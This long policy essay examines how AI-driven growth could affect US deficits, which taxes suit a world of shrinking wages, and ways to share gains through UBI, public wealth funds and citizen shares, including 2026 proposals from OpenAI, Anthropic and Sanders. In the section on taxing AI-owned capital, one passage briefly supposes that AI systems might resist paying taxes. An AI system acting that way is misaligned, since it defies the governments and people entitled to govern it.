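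CBO's director, Phillip Swagel, made a similar estimate of 5% to 6% in October. Treasury Secretary Bessent had said that 3% would be enough (Ma, 2026, *CBO chief warns it's 'probably not plausible' that a strong economy alone*), and the Penn Wharton Budget Model gives 3.5% to 4%. With the assumptions above, 3% growth would still add about 2 points of GDP to the debt in the first year. Bessent's figure works if the government pays about 2.4% interest, which is hard to reconcile with long-term yields at a 24-year high.

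Other fiscal models also find that AI helps but doesn't solve the problem. Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026), in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?*, estimate that a once-in-a-generation rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2% by 2036. They then add five effects that AI might have:

- People live longer and draw pensions for more years.
- Displaced workers need income support.
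- Income moves from wages to capital.
- Interest rates rise.
- An AI arms race increases defence spending.

Together, these could take back more than half the gain. *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System* (Iselin and Nunn, 2026) projects up to $216 billion of extra federal revenue by 2030 if AI brings rapid growth, about a ninth of this year's $1.9 trillion deficit.

A more pessimistic commentary in the Washington Examiner predicts that the deficit would grow. In its model, higher productivity raises interest rates and the price of health care, and federal spending rises by more than tax revenue. Health care becomes more expensive in this argument because hospitals remain inefficient while incomes rise elsewhere. The deficit would grow less, or shrink, if AI made hospitals much more productive too.

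### Official assumptions and OpenAI's world

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) expects AI to add 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over the coming decade. CBO's previous outlook did not highlight generative AI at all, according to the think tank Third Way. An extra 0.1 points a year would make the economy about 1% larger after ten years, compared with 9% in the most extreme scenario from Dynan and colleagues.

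Even that scenario is mild compared with others in post-AGI economics. If labour starts with 60% of income and all the extra output goes to capital, workers still receive 44% of income after 30 years, and 94% of them still have jobs. In Korinek and Suh's baseline AGI model, growth reaches 18% a year. After ten years at that rate, the economy would be more than four times as large as after ten years at the 1.8% that CBO expects.

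OpenAI asks governments to prepare for superintelligence that disrupts jobs, taxes and public systems at the same time, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Warns AI Could Hit Jobs, Taxes, and Society All at Once*. OpenAI's proposals do not specify a growth rate. None of the budget models described here covers a case where most people have no paid work.

CBO has good reason to be cautious, because Congress uses its forecasts to decide what the country can afford, and an overly optimistic forecast leads to more borrowing. A change of 0.1 percentage points in productivity growth moves ten-year deficits by about $300 billion. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom* (2026), which the Chinese site Huxiu summarises, Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies considers even CBO's small allowance premature. US labour productivity has grown by 2.4% a year since 2022, up from 1.3%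 between 2013 and 2019. Luck attributes the increase to companies shedding staff they had kept on during the pandemic. Industries that had kept on more staff saw larger gains, and none of six measures of AI use explained the difference.

However, no one can tell from past productivity what a technology that does not yet exist would do. If CBO's 0.1 points is an average over possible futures, it implies at most a 10% chance of growth like the fourth scenario's, even if AI adds nothing in every other future. Someone convinced by METR's trend would consider 10% too low. Swagel has said that CBO's next forecast, due in early 2027, will include its views on AI and show stronger growth, though not enough to close the deficit.

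The White House paper *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) predicts "a new wave of profound economic transformation" in the United States. The administration forecasts growth of 3.0% a year, which is 1.2 points above CBO's figure but still within the range of ordinary good years. Both the administration and CBO are planning for an economy in which most adults work.

### What to tax when wages shrink

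OpenAI's April paper suggests higher taxes on capital gains "at the top", corporate income and "sustained AI-driven returns", and perhaps on automated labour, according to Fortune (2026). Korinek and Lockwood think the right choice of taxes depends on who uses the economy's output. In their post-labour stage, machines do most of the work but people still consume the output. In a later, AGI-centred stage, AI systems also use a growing share of resources for their own purposes.

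For the post-labour stage they favour taxing consumption. A 25% tax on everything people buy takes the same amount as a 20% tax on wages and existing wealth, because the state gets a fifth of the money either way. The consumption tax takes that fifth whether people spend now or in 30 years, whereas a tax on investment returns takes a larger share the longer they wait. If savings earn 10% a year, $100 grows to $1,745 in 30 years, but a 30% tax on each year's return reduces that to $761.

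The usual objection to consumption taxes is that poor people spend a larger share of their income. The reply is to return the revenue in equal payments. If one person spends $20,000 before tax and another spends $200,000, a 25% tax collects $55,000, and an equal split leaves the first person $22,500 better off. Evasion is harder to answer. Raising all current US tax revenue this way would take a rate of about 37.5%, which would give buyers and sellers a strong reason to deal in cash. Retired people would also pay tax when they spent savings from wages that the state had already taxed.

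**Capital gains.** The venture capitalist Vinod Khosla wants to tax capital gains like wages and exempt people earning under $100,000 from federal income tax. He estimates that people who earn more than $10 million a year pay 40% of all capital gains tax (Fortune, 2026). But owners can respond to a higher rate by selling less, and gains on assets they hold until death are exempt. The law professor Zachary Liscow, whom Dynan and colleagues cite, would therefore end that exemption as well as raise rates. This would remove the main way to avoid the tax, though owners could still delay it for decades.

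**Corporate profits.** Companies can move profits and new investment abroad, so a country that raises its rate alone gains less revenue and loses more growth than it would in a closed economy. International coordination would help but is hard to achieve. A country acting alone can still protect investment by letting firms deduct all of it immediately. Suppose the tax rate is 50%. A firm that invests 100 gets 50 back from the state. If the project returns 110, the state takes 55 and the firm keeps 55 on the 50 it put in, the same 10% return as without the tax. If the project returns 200, the state receives 100 for its 50. The tax therefore raises money from exceptional profits, which economists call rents, and leaves ordinary projects worthwhile. To work fully, it must also refund firms whose projects fail. Some of the high profits it taxes are a reward for taking that risk rather than rents.

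**Land and other fixed resources.** Nobody can move land abroad or produce less of it, so a tax on its unimproved value does not slow investment. Assessors have trouble separating the value of land from that of the buildings on it, and the tax would raise only modest revenue today. Korinek and Lockwood argue that it becomes more worthwhile as wages shrink, and they suggest similar taxes on radio spectrum, satellite orbits and unique datasets. A government has to make sure that the supply of the resource is fixed. The supply of rare earths, for example, is not, because companies find more deposits when exploration pays.

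**Computing.** A tax on chips or data centres is easy to understand, and some supporters want it partly because it would slow AI down. It is seriously flawed as a source of revenue in the post-labour stage because it raises costs for every hospital and factory that uses AI and discourages building more computing capacity. Data centres can also move to avoid it. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax AI services only when a consumer buys them, so a household would pay tax on its AI tutor but a drug company would pay none on the computing it uses for research.

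**Automated labour.** A robot tax has the same drawback, and officials would have to decide whether a spreadsheet or a self-checkout till counts as a robot. Its defenders can point out that existing tax law already favours machines, taxing returns on new equipment at about 6% while payroll taxes take about 15% of wages. Korinek and Stiglitz add that a robot tax could encourage inventors to make tools that help workers. That benefit lasts only while human work has substantial value, which is an argument for introducing the tax early.

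### When AI systems absorb the output

A consumption tax collects nothing from income that is reinvested. If a few owners who already have everything they want reinvest nearly all their profits, or if AI systems decide to keep building, most output goes to investment rather than consumption. In that case, Korinek and Lockwood reverse their advice and recommend making a tax on AI capital the main source of revenue.

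Taxing AI-owned capital is like harvesting a growing tree. Suppose AI systems own capital worth 100, which grows to 120 in a year after the systems' own spending. A 4% tax then gives people 4.8 and leaves 115.2 to keep growing. An 11% tax gives them 13.2 but leaves only 106.8. After 14 years, the lower tax brings in more each year because the capital has grown much faster.

In the simplest model, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly about 4% a year, and does not depend on how productive the AI is. If people care more about keeping consumption steady over time, the best rate in the same example rises to about 11%, because they would rather have some of the future abundance now. Taxes on rents could go much higher, close to 100%, because rents are by definition income beyond what the owner needs to go ahead.

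Corporate tax offers a starting point for taxing AI systems, because it already applies to entities that aren't people. But the model gives no weight to the AI systems' welfare and assumes they will keep paying the tax. A government that depended on them for nearly all its revenue might struggle to enforce a tax they resisted. Korinek and Lockwood suggest that acquiring public stakes in AI companies before a government becomes that dependent could provide a basis for sharing the benefits.

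## Ways to share the gains, and who controls the capital

A government that has taxed the gains from AI, or taken shares in the companies that earn them, still has to decide what citizens receive. It can send cash, provide free services, pay out the income of a public fund or give people assets of their own. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) ranks the main proposals by how much control citizens get over the capital. The table runs from least control to most and adds three proposals that the paper does not rank, placed by the same test: shorter working weeks, a negative income tax and free services.

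| Instrument | What goes in | What citizens get | Who controls the capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter working week at full pay | Employers' productivity gains | Free time, for employees only | Private owners |
| Universal basic income (UBI) | Tax revenue | The same cash payment for everyone | Private owners, whom the state taxes and regulates |
| Negative income tax | Tax revenue | Cash that shrinks as income rises | As with UBI |
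| Universal basic services | Tax revenue | Free healthcare, housing, food and transport | As with UBI, except for what the state runs itself |
| Public wealth fund | Shares, oil income or borrowed money | Dividends or public services | The state, as a shareholder |
| Universal basic capital (UBC) | Shares, or money to buy them | Income-producing assets of their own | Citizens, as shareholders |
| UBC with "kill switches" | Machines and buildings | Assets that their owners can shut down | Citizens, directly |

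### What each instrument pays and costs

A UBI of $12,000 a year for 340 million Americans would cost $4.1 trillion, almost 13% of GDP and nearly three quarters of what the federal government now collects. The usual worry is that people would work less. In a trial that Altman helped to fund, Eva Vivalt and colleagues studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. The recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group who received $50 a month. Lost hours matter while employers need workers, but much less once machines can do the same jobs.

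A negative income tax pays

transfer = guarantee − rate × earnings

until the transfer reaches zero. With a guarantee of $12,000 and a rate of 50%, someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and the payments stop at $24,000. A UBI of $12,000 combined with an extra 50% tax on the first $24,000 of earnings would leave every person with exactly the same money. The difference is that the state sends out far more and takes much of it back. If wages disappeared, a negative income tax based on earnings would turn into a UBI, because everyone would qualify for the full guarantee. To exclude people who live off investments, the formula would have to count their investment income too.

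Universal basic services would extend a Nordic welfare state to cover food and housing. Unlike cash, they protect people from rising prices. If rents in a city double, a tenant with a $12,000 UBI may have to leave, while a tenant in free public housing can stay. But the tenant in public housing can't move somewhere cheaper and spend the difference on something else.

Universal basic capital already exists in the United States on a small scale. The government puts $1,000 into an investment account for each child born from 2025 to 2028. At 5% a year after inflation, that grows to about $2,400 by age 18, which is not enough to live on. The accounts would have to start with much more money, or open long before wages fall, to replace anyone's income.

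A shorter working week requires no payment from the state. OpenAI proposed that employers and unions test a 32-hour week at full pay in temporary pilots, and make it permanent if productivity holds up, The Decoder reported. Cutting a 40-hour week to 32 hours for the same pay raises the cost of each hour by 25%, so output per hour has to rise by 25% to cover it. At the recent American productivity growth rate of 2.1% a year, that takes nearly 11 years, with nothing left over for higher pay. Companies can sometimes achieve the gain faster. In a British trial in 2022, 56 of 61 companies chose to continue with a four-day week after six months, though companies that volunteer probably expect it to suit them. The policy helps only people who have a job, and employers have little reason to offer it to staff whom a machine could replace.

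### How much control ownership brings

With a UBI, citizens influence companies only by voting for politicians, who can tax and regulate firms that do business in the country. A public fund also gives the state votes at shareholder meetings, and it keeps receiving dividends if a company moves abroad, where a national tax might not reach. Under UBC, citizens get those votes and dividends themselves.

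At the far end of their scale, Trammell and Ho imagine that each citizen owns some valuable equipment fitted with a device that can redirect, shut down or destroy it. They admit the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version would be immensely dangerous. If thousands of strangers could switch off a power station, it would be an obvious target for blackmail. Trammell and Ho use the idea to show what tangible control would look like if shares turned out to give their owners no real power.

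The order is not strict. Ten million people with a few shares each rarely vote together, so a public fund holding one large block might give them more influence than they would have separately. Companies can also issue shares with unequal votes. Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta with less than 15% of its shares. A 5% citizens' stake in a company like that would give citizens dividends but no power to outvote the controlling shareholder.

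### Whether transfers would last without bargaining power

The case for giving citizens capital, rather than only its income, is largely political. Industrialists in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries needed many workers who could read, follow instructions and turn up on time. Factories brought those workers together in cities, where they could organise, and their strikes cost the owners money. Trammell and Ho describe the argument that democracy and the welfare state flourished partly for this reason. If robots do all the work, strikes won't reduce output, and elites will have less reason to pay for other people's schooling or health. A UBI would then depend on the state's willingness to keep taxing owners to support people whom neither the state nor the owners need.

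Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine called this danger the "intelligence curse" in 2025, by analogy with the "resource curse" in countries where oil pays for the government and rulers can ignore their citizens.

Rich countries already support many people whose work employers don't want, including the elderly, the disabled and the destitute. Trammell and Ho explain that this support can continue without any threat from the recipients because the wealthy police one another. A rich person who cheats on taxes faces a legal system funded by all the other taxpayers, who keep funding it partly because they would face the same punishment if they stopped.

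Pensions are weaker evidence for this reply than they seem, because pensioners vote in large numbers, most of them paid in for decades, and taxpayers expect to grow old themselves. Support for people severely disabled since birth is a better comparison, because most taxpayers never expect to need it. That support has lasted for generations, though usually at a modest level.

The Gulf monarchies of Kuwait and Qatar have lived mainly on oil and gas for decades and barely tax their citizens' wages, yet those citizens receive free healthcare, subsidies and secure public jobs. So generous transfers can survive where the state does not depend on people's labour. But the recipients have limited power over their rulers, and most residents of both countries are foreign workers who share in few of the benefits. Norway, by contrast, was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one afterwards.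 A country that enters the transition to AGI with strong courts and elections may keep both its transfers and its democracy, which is a reason to settle early how the gains will be shared.

Trammell and Ho also consider relying on the rich to make an annual gift to everyone else and to do business only with others who give. They know of nobody who proposes this, since a quarrel among the donors could end the gifts.

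Citizens who own shares still face political risk, because a government that can cancel a UBI can also confiscate shares. But confiscation is harder than cancelling a UBI if citizens hold the same ordinary shares as billionaires. A law that took citizens' shares would then threaten billionaires' shares too, giving the wealthy a reason to resist it. Citizens would lose that protection if they held a special class of non-voting shares with its own rules.

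### Shares or cash

Even if widespread ownership makes people safer, the state could send cash and let them buy shares themselves. People who valued security could buy voting stock or a small farm, while those who trusted the state to keep paying could spend it all. Trammell and Ho compare this choice to the old dispute over whether to give poor people money or food stamps, and see three reasons why a government might still hand out the assets.

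People may save too little or invest badly, because they grew up in a world where they could fall back on work. Starting in 1992, for example, Russia's government gave almost every citizen a voucher for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply for cash during severe inflation, and managers and investors bought up the companies. A ban on selling would have prevented this, but it would also have stopped a family from selling to pay for an operation.

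Who owns capital also affects other people. One person's decision to sell their capital to a billionaire does little harm, but a hundred million such decisions could leave a few people in control of an economy of autonomous machines. Trammell and Ho mention the risk that the wealthiest could use self-replicating drones to gain undue power. Each seller has no reason to consider this risk, just as a driver has little reason to consider how exhaust fumes affect others.

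Many of the most valuable AI companies have been private, and only large investors could buy into them. A public fund can invest in them on everyone's behalf. It can also cast shareholder votes for millions of people, so that each of them doesn't have to study the companies' finances. Both are reasons to prefer a public fund to individual accounts, though the accounts may be safer if the state becomes unreliable. A country could use both, with a fund that buys the assets and a rule that gradually transfers them to citizens.

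### The Alaskan and Norwegian funds

Alaska puts part of its oil income into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund has over $89 billion in assets and paid each Alaskan $1,000 in 2025, according to a summary of Bernie Sanders's bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*. Alaska has about 740,000 residents, so the fund holds roughly $120,000 per person. The dividend was less than 1% of that, because the state now spends most of the money it takes from the fund on public services.

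The Norwegian fund is more than three times as large per citizen. It manages well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 a person, and owns more than 2% of all European shares (Zuckerman 2026, *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*). The government aims to spend about 3% of the fund a year, or some $11,700 a citizen, on public services rather than cheques to citizens.

A public fund does not necessarily guarantee its beneficiaries an income. Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's fund but not the dividend. When oil income fell in 2016, Governor Bill Walker cut the payment from about $2,050 to $1,022, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut the following year. If each resident had owned shares in the fund, the governor would have needed a new tax to take the same money.

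Both governments built their funds by saving oil income. The US government runs a deficit, and Zuckerman reports that economists on the left and the right have warned that it would have to borrow to start a fund. Borrowing to buy shares makes money only if the shares return more than the interest on the debt. Matching Norway's $390,000 per person for 340 million Americans would take $133 trillion, about three quarters of what American households owned in mid-2025.

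The Norwegian fund also invests only abroad, so that a fall in the oil price doesn't hit the government's income and its savings at once. But if an American fund were made up of American AI companies, a crash in those companies would cut tax revenue and dividends in the same year. That would matter less if the fund were meant to insure people against losing their jobs to AI, because the shares should be worth most in the futures where wages are lowest.

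### The offers and bills of 2026

In April 2026 OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund for "every citizen—including those not invested in financial markets" (quoted by Gardels). The fund would hold long-term assets in AI companies and the wider economy, and pay the returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left policymakers and companies to work out the financing together. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman had suggested a levy under which large companies would hand over 2.5% of their value in shares every year. If citizens kept all those shares, they would own about 20% of the companies after nine years.

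Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had been privately suggesting a government stake to Trump's officials well before the subject became popular. On 2 June Sanders announced a much larger version. AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax in stock, giving the public half of each company through a fund. The fund would pay dividends and support education, healthcare and housing. The bill is unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress, according to Roll Call (2026).

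A company with 100 shares would pay the tax by issuing another 100 to the fund, so it would need no cash, but the existing owners' stake would fall by half. Because the full tax applies once a company crosses the threshold, one whose sales rose from $199 million to $201 million would go from owing nothing to owing a 50% stake. That gives companies a strong reason to stay small, split up or move.

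Trump liked the general idea. He told reporters that it "almost becomes a partnership with the American public" (Axios, *Trump*, 2026). People in the industry were then discussing stakes of 1% to 5%. Vice President Vance said the president preferred equity to cash payouts. The administration had already taken 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, for about $8.9 billion. By July 2026 Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400%, a gain on the government's stake of roughly $100 for each American.

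At the start of July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of the company. Altman wanted every leading American AI developer to contribute the same share to a fund modelled on Alaska's, but none of the others had indicated they would, according to *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* in Tom's Hardware. A source told Axios that the conversations were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, 2026). The government used an existing law on chip subsidies to take its stake in Intel, but a deal with the AI companies would probably need an act of Congress.

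Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) says the central challenge is sharing the gains widely, rather than stimulating growth. Its proposals depend on the unemployment rate. With unemployment around 5%, Anthropic would open individual capital accounts to more people and let the accounts hold stakes in AI companies. Amodei points out that existing accounts can hold only index funds. Children, young adults and workers in exposed jobs could draw on the money when they change careers, according to Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions*. At 10%, the main proposal is longer and more uniform unemployment insurance.

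For scenarios beyond historical peaks, Anthropic lists UBI, AI wealth funds, shares for workers and much larger capital accounts, but Gizmodo reports that the company isn't ready to advocate any of them. In an earlier paper, Anthropic also reserved wealth funds for its fastest scenarios. Amodei has suggested funding a UBI through taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains, according to Fortune (2026).

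Starting the accounts early makes sense because capital needs time to grow. The same is true of a wealth fund, so waiting to start one until unemployment has passed every historical peak is a problem. The shares it would buy may also cost far more by then.

### Why the size of the stake decides the matter

In March 2026 investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion. A 5% stake was therefore worth $42.6 billion:

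$42.6 billion / 340 million people ≈ $125 each

At a return of 4%, each American would receive $5 a year.

OpenAI's value has risen since then, but it is uncertain by how much. *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026) reported that in September investors offered money at a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while the company thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. By 1 December it had lowered its target to $1.25 trillion after weaker interest than it expected and had not completed the round, according to *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic had a market value of about $1.75 trillion after its first day of public trading on 19 November, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (The Straits Times, 2026).

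The next table also includes the companies covered by Senator Bernie Sanders's bill. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, values a half share of them at $7 trillion, which implies a total value of about $14 trillion.

| Public stake | Value of the stake | For each of 340 million people | Yearly return at 4% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI at $852 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $5 |
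| 5% of OpenAI at $1.25 trillion | $62.5 billion | $184 | $7 |
| 5% of Anthropic at $1.75 trillion | $87.5 billion | $257 | $10 |
| 5% of all companies in Sanders's bill | $700 billion | $2,060 | $82 |
| 50% of the same companies | $7 trillion | $20,600 | $824 |

Sanders's office expects a dividend of $1,000 a person because it assumes the fund would pay out 5% a year, Tom's Hardware reported. Even a half stake in the industry, at its 2026 value, would pay each person about a month's rent a year. If OpenAI reached ten times its latest target valuation, a 5% stake would still earn only about $74 a person each year.

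Now suppose that capital earns 80% of national income, as it might late in the transition, and that a public fund owns 20% of all capital, including buildings, factories and data centres. The fund receives

0.20 × 0.80 = 16% of national income

US national income is roughly $80,000 a person. Without growth, 16% of it would be about $12,800 each, enough to cover the $12,000 UBI. That is over 2,500 times each person's return on 5% of OpenAI at its March value.

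That figure assumes the fund pays out everything. If other owners reinvest and the fund doesn't, its share of the capital shrinks. To keep its 20%, the fund has to grow as fast as the capital stock, at a rate *g*, so from a return of *r* it can pay out only

16% × (1 − *g*/*r*)

With a return of 10% and capital growing by 6% a year, this is 6.4% of national income, or about $5,100 a person at first. If the fund paid out the full 16% instead, its share of the capital would fall from 20% to about 10% in 12 years.

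Reaching 20% would be hard. The Federal Reserve estimates that American households were worth about $176 trillion in mid-2025, and a fifth of that is around $35 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. A government could get there slowly through a levy paid in shares, like Altman's, but not through donations from a few AI companies, because most capital lies outside them. A stake in AI companies alone would pay everyone an income only if those companies earned a large part of all profits, and much of the gain may go instead to the owners of land, chips and power stations.

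For the government, the 5% stake is worth about as much as raising the company's federal tax rate from 21% to 25%. Out of $100 of profit, the company pays $21 in federal tax and keeps $79, and a 5% shareholder's part of that is $3.95. Unlike a tax increase, the stake keeps its value to the government if the company moves abroad, and it lets the public gain from a rise in the share price before the company makes any profit. But Congress can raise a tax rate without becoming a shareholder in the companies it regulates.

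### The government as regulator and shareholder

The Financial Times published its report six days after OpenAI had delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. If the government owned a stake in the company, it would profit from a launch it might have to stop. A 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion and give Washington a financial reason to help that company grow, according to Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026). Zuckerman fears that a fund may simply protect AI companies from regulation and competition. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Sebastian Mallaby similarly suggested that Altman might be trying to win over the government or the public.

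An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked like a "political move" to gain favour with the administration. David Sherman, a strategist at a rival computing network, complained that a stake would give one company the government's endorsement while others struggle to afford chips.

The more of the AI industry the government owns, the more it loses when a safety rule lowers the value of AI companies. If a rule cut OpenAI's value by 10%, a 5% stake would lose about $6 billion, roughly a thousandth of federal revenue. The Treasury already receives 21% of the company's profits through the corporate tax, so the stake would add only modestly to the temptation to avoid such rules, though a falling share price is much more visible than a lost tax payment. If the government owned half the industry and a rule cut the industry's value by 10%, the loss would be $700 billion.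 Voters would see that loss in their dividends, so a fund large enough to support people would also be large enough to make regulation unpopular.

Sanders expects ownership to strengthen public control. His fund would hold half of the voting shares and could block decisions that hurt Americans, which is faster than passing a law. His office also says that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government. The government would pay nothing for the shares, so it would lose no purchase money, but the dividend would suffer, and so would any school or clinic that relied on it. His bill to ban superintelligence would also shrink the fund if the ban worked and investors value the companies partly in the hope that they will build it.

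Separating the two roles would help. An independent board could manage the shares while another agency tests the models. The fund could also hold shares across the whole market instead of in a few developers. It would then have a financial interest in good safety rules, because an AI-assisted cyberattack would damage banks, hospitals and power companies it partly owns. The diversified fund OpenAI proposed in April is better in this respect than its July offer of its own shares.

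### People in countries without AI companies

All of these funds would pay the citizens of one country, but AI could take work from people in many others. About 1.8 million people in the Philippines work in call centres and other outsourced services, which earned about $38 billion in 2024. If AI took over half of that business at a fifth of the price, the Philippines would lose $19 billion a year, AI companies would receive $3.8 billion, and the customers, many of them American, would save $15.2 billion. The US government could tax much of both gains but would have no obligation to compensate Filipino workers, and their own government could tax little of either.

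Neither company offers those workers an income. OpenAI wrote mostly about the United States, but added that "the conversation—and the solutions—must ultimately be global". Its proposals for AI institutes and affordable access would not pay anyone abroad. Anthropic said it wrote its framework about the United States because Anthropic is an American company, and called the framework's principles global.

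Governments have offered little more. The US AI Action Plan treats other countries mainly as customers for American technology and as allies against China, and the European and British plans concern domestic industry. In February 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a $3 billion fund to build AI skills, data and computing in developing countries. That is less than 50 cents for each of the nearly seven billion people who live there, and the money would go to training and equipment rather than income.

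The reply about existing welfare states is weakest here. The rich countries of the OECD spend about 21% of their output on social programmes at home. Their foreign aid in 2024 was about 0.33% of national income, and the United States has since dismantled its main aid agency. Taxpayers have been far less willing to support strangers abroad than at home, and citizens of poor countries can't vote for the politicians who would have to tax AI companies.

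**A promise by the companies.** In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise to donate part of any truly extraordinary profits. In their illustration, it gives nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part from 0.1% to 1%, 20% on the part from 1% to 10%, and 50% above that. World output is about $120 trillion, so a company with profits of $2.4 trillion would owe

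1% × $1.08 trillion + 20% × $1.2 trillion ≈ $251 billion

That is about $31 for each person on Earth, or a little over $300 for each of the 800 million poorest. The best time to ask a company for the promise is before the money exists, when making it costs almost nothing. The difficulty is holding the company to it later. OpenAI once capped its investors' returns and meant the excess to benefit humanity, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025. Its charitable foundation kept about 26% of the company, several times the stake discussed with the US government. The foundation is free to spend abroad, but its board decides how much.

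**Taxes where the customers are.** In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed in outline that the largest multinationals should pay some tax wherever they sell. Their customers' countries would be able to tax a quarter of any profit above 10% of sales. For a company with sales of $400 billion and profits of $200 billion, $160 billion would be above that threshold, so those countries could tax $40 billion. A country with 0.1% of the sales could tax $40 million, which would raise $10 million at a 25% rate. Poor countries buy little AI, so they would gain little even if the agreement worked. The agreement never came into force, and Trump withdrew American support in January 2025. The US has threatened tariffs on countries that tax digital companies on their own, and Canada gave up its tax in June 2025.

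**Shares.** Any government with savings can buy shares in listed companies, and dividends cross borders more easily than taxes do. *Norway Should Buy OpenAI* (Zachary Jones, 2026) proposes that Norway's sovereign wealth fund buy the whole company, then worth about $800 billion, and hand it to an international institution. Jones admits that the fund would have to sell 40% of its portfolio and break its own mandate, and that the US government would clearly block the purchase. Buying small stakes in many companies avoids all of these obstacles, and Norway's fund already does this. But the countries most in need have no such savings. A country with an annual income of $1,000 per person that saved 1% of it each year would have about $100 per person after ten years, before any returns.

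**More companies in more countries.** The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* proposes a deal between the United States and China that would make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. Competition would lower prices and leave less profit for any one country to keep. Cheap AI could be worth more to a village without a doctor than a small dividend. But well over a hundred countries would still have no such company, and the plan requires the leaders to give up their advantage voluntarily.

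Sharing the 5% stake with the whole world would not help much either. At OpenAI's latest target value, it would earn about 30 cents per person each year. A fund holding about a fifth of the world's capital would help substantially, but no institution has the power to collect that capital. The United States, where the most important companies are based, has rejected even the modest tax agreement.

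## Planning when the assumption may be wrong

A public fund large enough to support a whole country takes decades to build, so a government has to start saving long before it knows whether wages will collapse. The preparation may prove unnecessary if superintelligence never comes, but waiting could leave the country unprepared if it does.

### What each mistake costs

In *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray*, a commentary for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, O'Shaughnessy (2023) warned about preparing for something that might not happen. Western leaders had only just begun to mention superintelligence in public. O'Shaughnessy was mainly concerned that it would divert attention from AI already in use. The White House had just negotiated voluntary commitments with AI companies, but these covered only models more powerful than any then in use, so the companies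 promised little about the reliability or economic effects of the products they were already selling.

O'Shaughnessy also feared that belief in imminent superintelligence would make damaging measures look reasonable. The United States might tighten its chip restrictions on China enough to worsen the conflict between the two countries, or require licences that small and open-source developers couldn't afford. If officials treated AI as a national security issue, they would make decisions in forums that exclude civil rights groups and poorer countries.

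O'Shaughnessy's technical warning, that the gains from more data and computing power might not last, now looks weak. Three years later, a mathematician at Anthropic used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The political warning, that a focus on superintelligence diverts attention from problems such as job losses and inequality, looks stronger. The director of national intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force, and none of its announced tasks covers wages or benefits. But this criticism no longer fits the companies' economic papers very well, because OpenAI and Anthropic now use advanced AI as an argument for better unemployment insurance.

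Governments that don't plan for AGI would have to improvise if it arrived. Between April 2025 and May 2026, the research organisation RAND ran 26 tabletop games in which people from government, business and civil society responded to crises caused by AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) reports that players in nearly every game warned of AGI displacing whole categories of workers, which could overwhelm existing safety nets. The crises were built into the games, so the results can help identify gaps in a government's preparations but can't be used to estimate how likely such a crisis is.

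The pandemic, a smaller shock, has already exposed some of those gaps. The old computer systems that many US states use for unemployment insurance couldn't keep up with the number of claims. States took months to deliver emergency extensions and made billions of dollars in improper payments, as Anthropic points out. Only 52% of the world's population has any social protection, so many countries would have to build a payment system during a crisis.

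### When early preparation pays

Suppose a country would lose 400 billion over ten years if machines displaced much of its workforce and it had not prepared. An early programme of new taxes, training and public investment costs 60 billion and cuts that loss to 100 billion. A standby plan costs only 5 billion, because the government updates its payment systems and passes laws that take effect if jobs disappear. Help then arrives later, so the loss falls only to 200 billion.

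| Choice | Total cost if jobs hold up | Total cost if jobs collapse | Expected cost at a 10% chance of collapse | At 30% | At 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 400 | 40 | 120 | 280 |
| Standby plan | 5 | 205 | 25 | 65 | 145 |
| Early programme | 60 | 160 | 70 | 90 | 130 |

If *p* is the chance of a collapse, the early programme beats doing nothing when

60 + 100*p* < 400*p*

which means when *p* is above 20%. The standby plan changes the answer. It beats doing nothing once *p* is above 2.5%, and the early programme overtakes it only above 55%. Someone who thinks a collapse unlikely and someone who thinks it about as likely as not should both choose the standby plan.

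These thresholds depend on how well the preparations work. If the early programme cut the loss only to 300 billion, it would beat doing nothing only at probabilities above 60%. The thresholds also depend on what else the money could do, which is O'Shaughnessy's point about diversion. If spending the same 60 billion on today's schools and clinics would bring benefits worth 90 billion, the real cost of the programme is 90 billion, and its threshold against doing nothing rises from 20% to 30%.

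A very large possible loss lowers the probability at which preparing is worth its cost. Someone who expects superintelligence to threaten civilisation might put the loss at 40,000 billion. If the early programme still prevented three quarters of that loss, preparing would be worth its cost at a probability of 0.2%. Almost any policy, including a harmful one, passes a test with a loss this large, so the test can't replace evidence that the policy would work.

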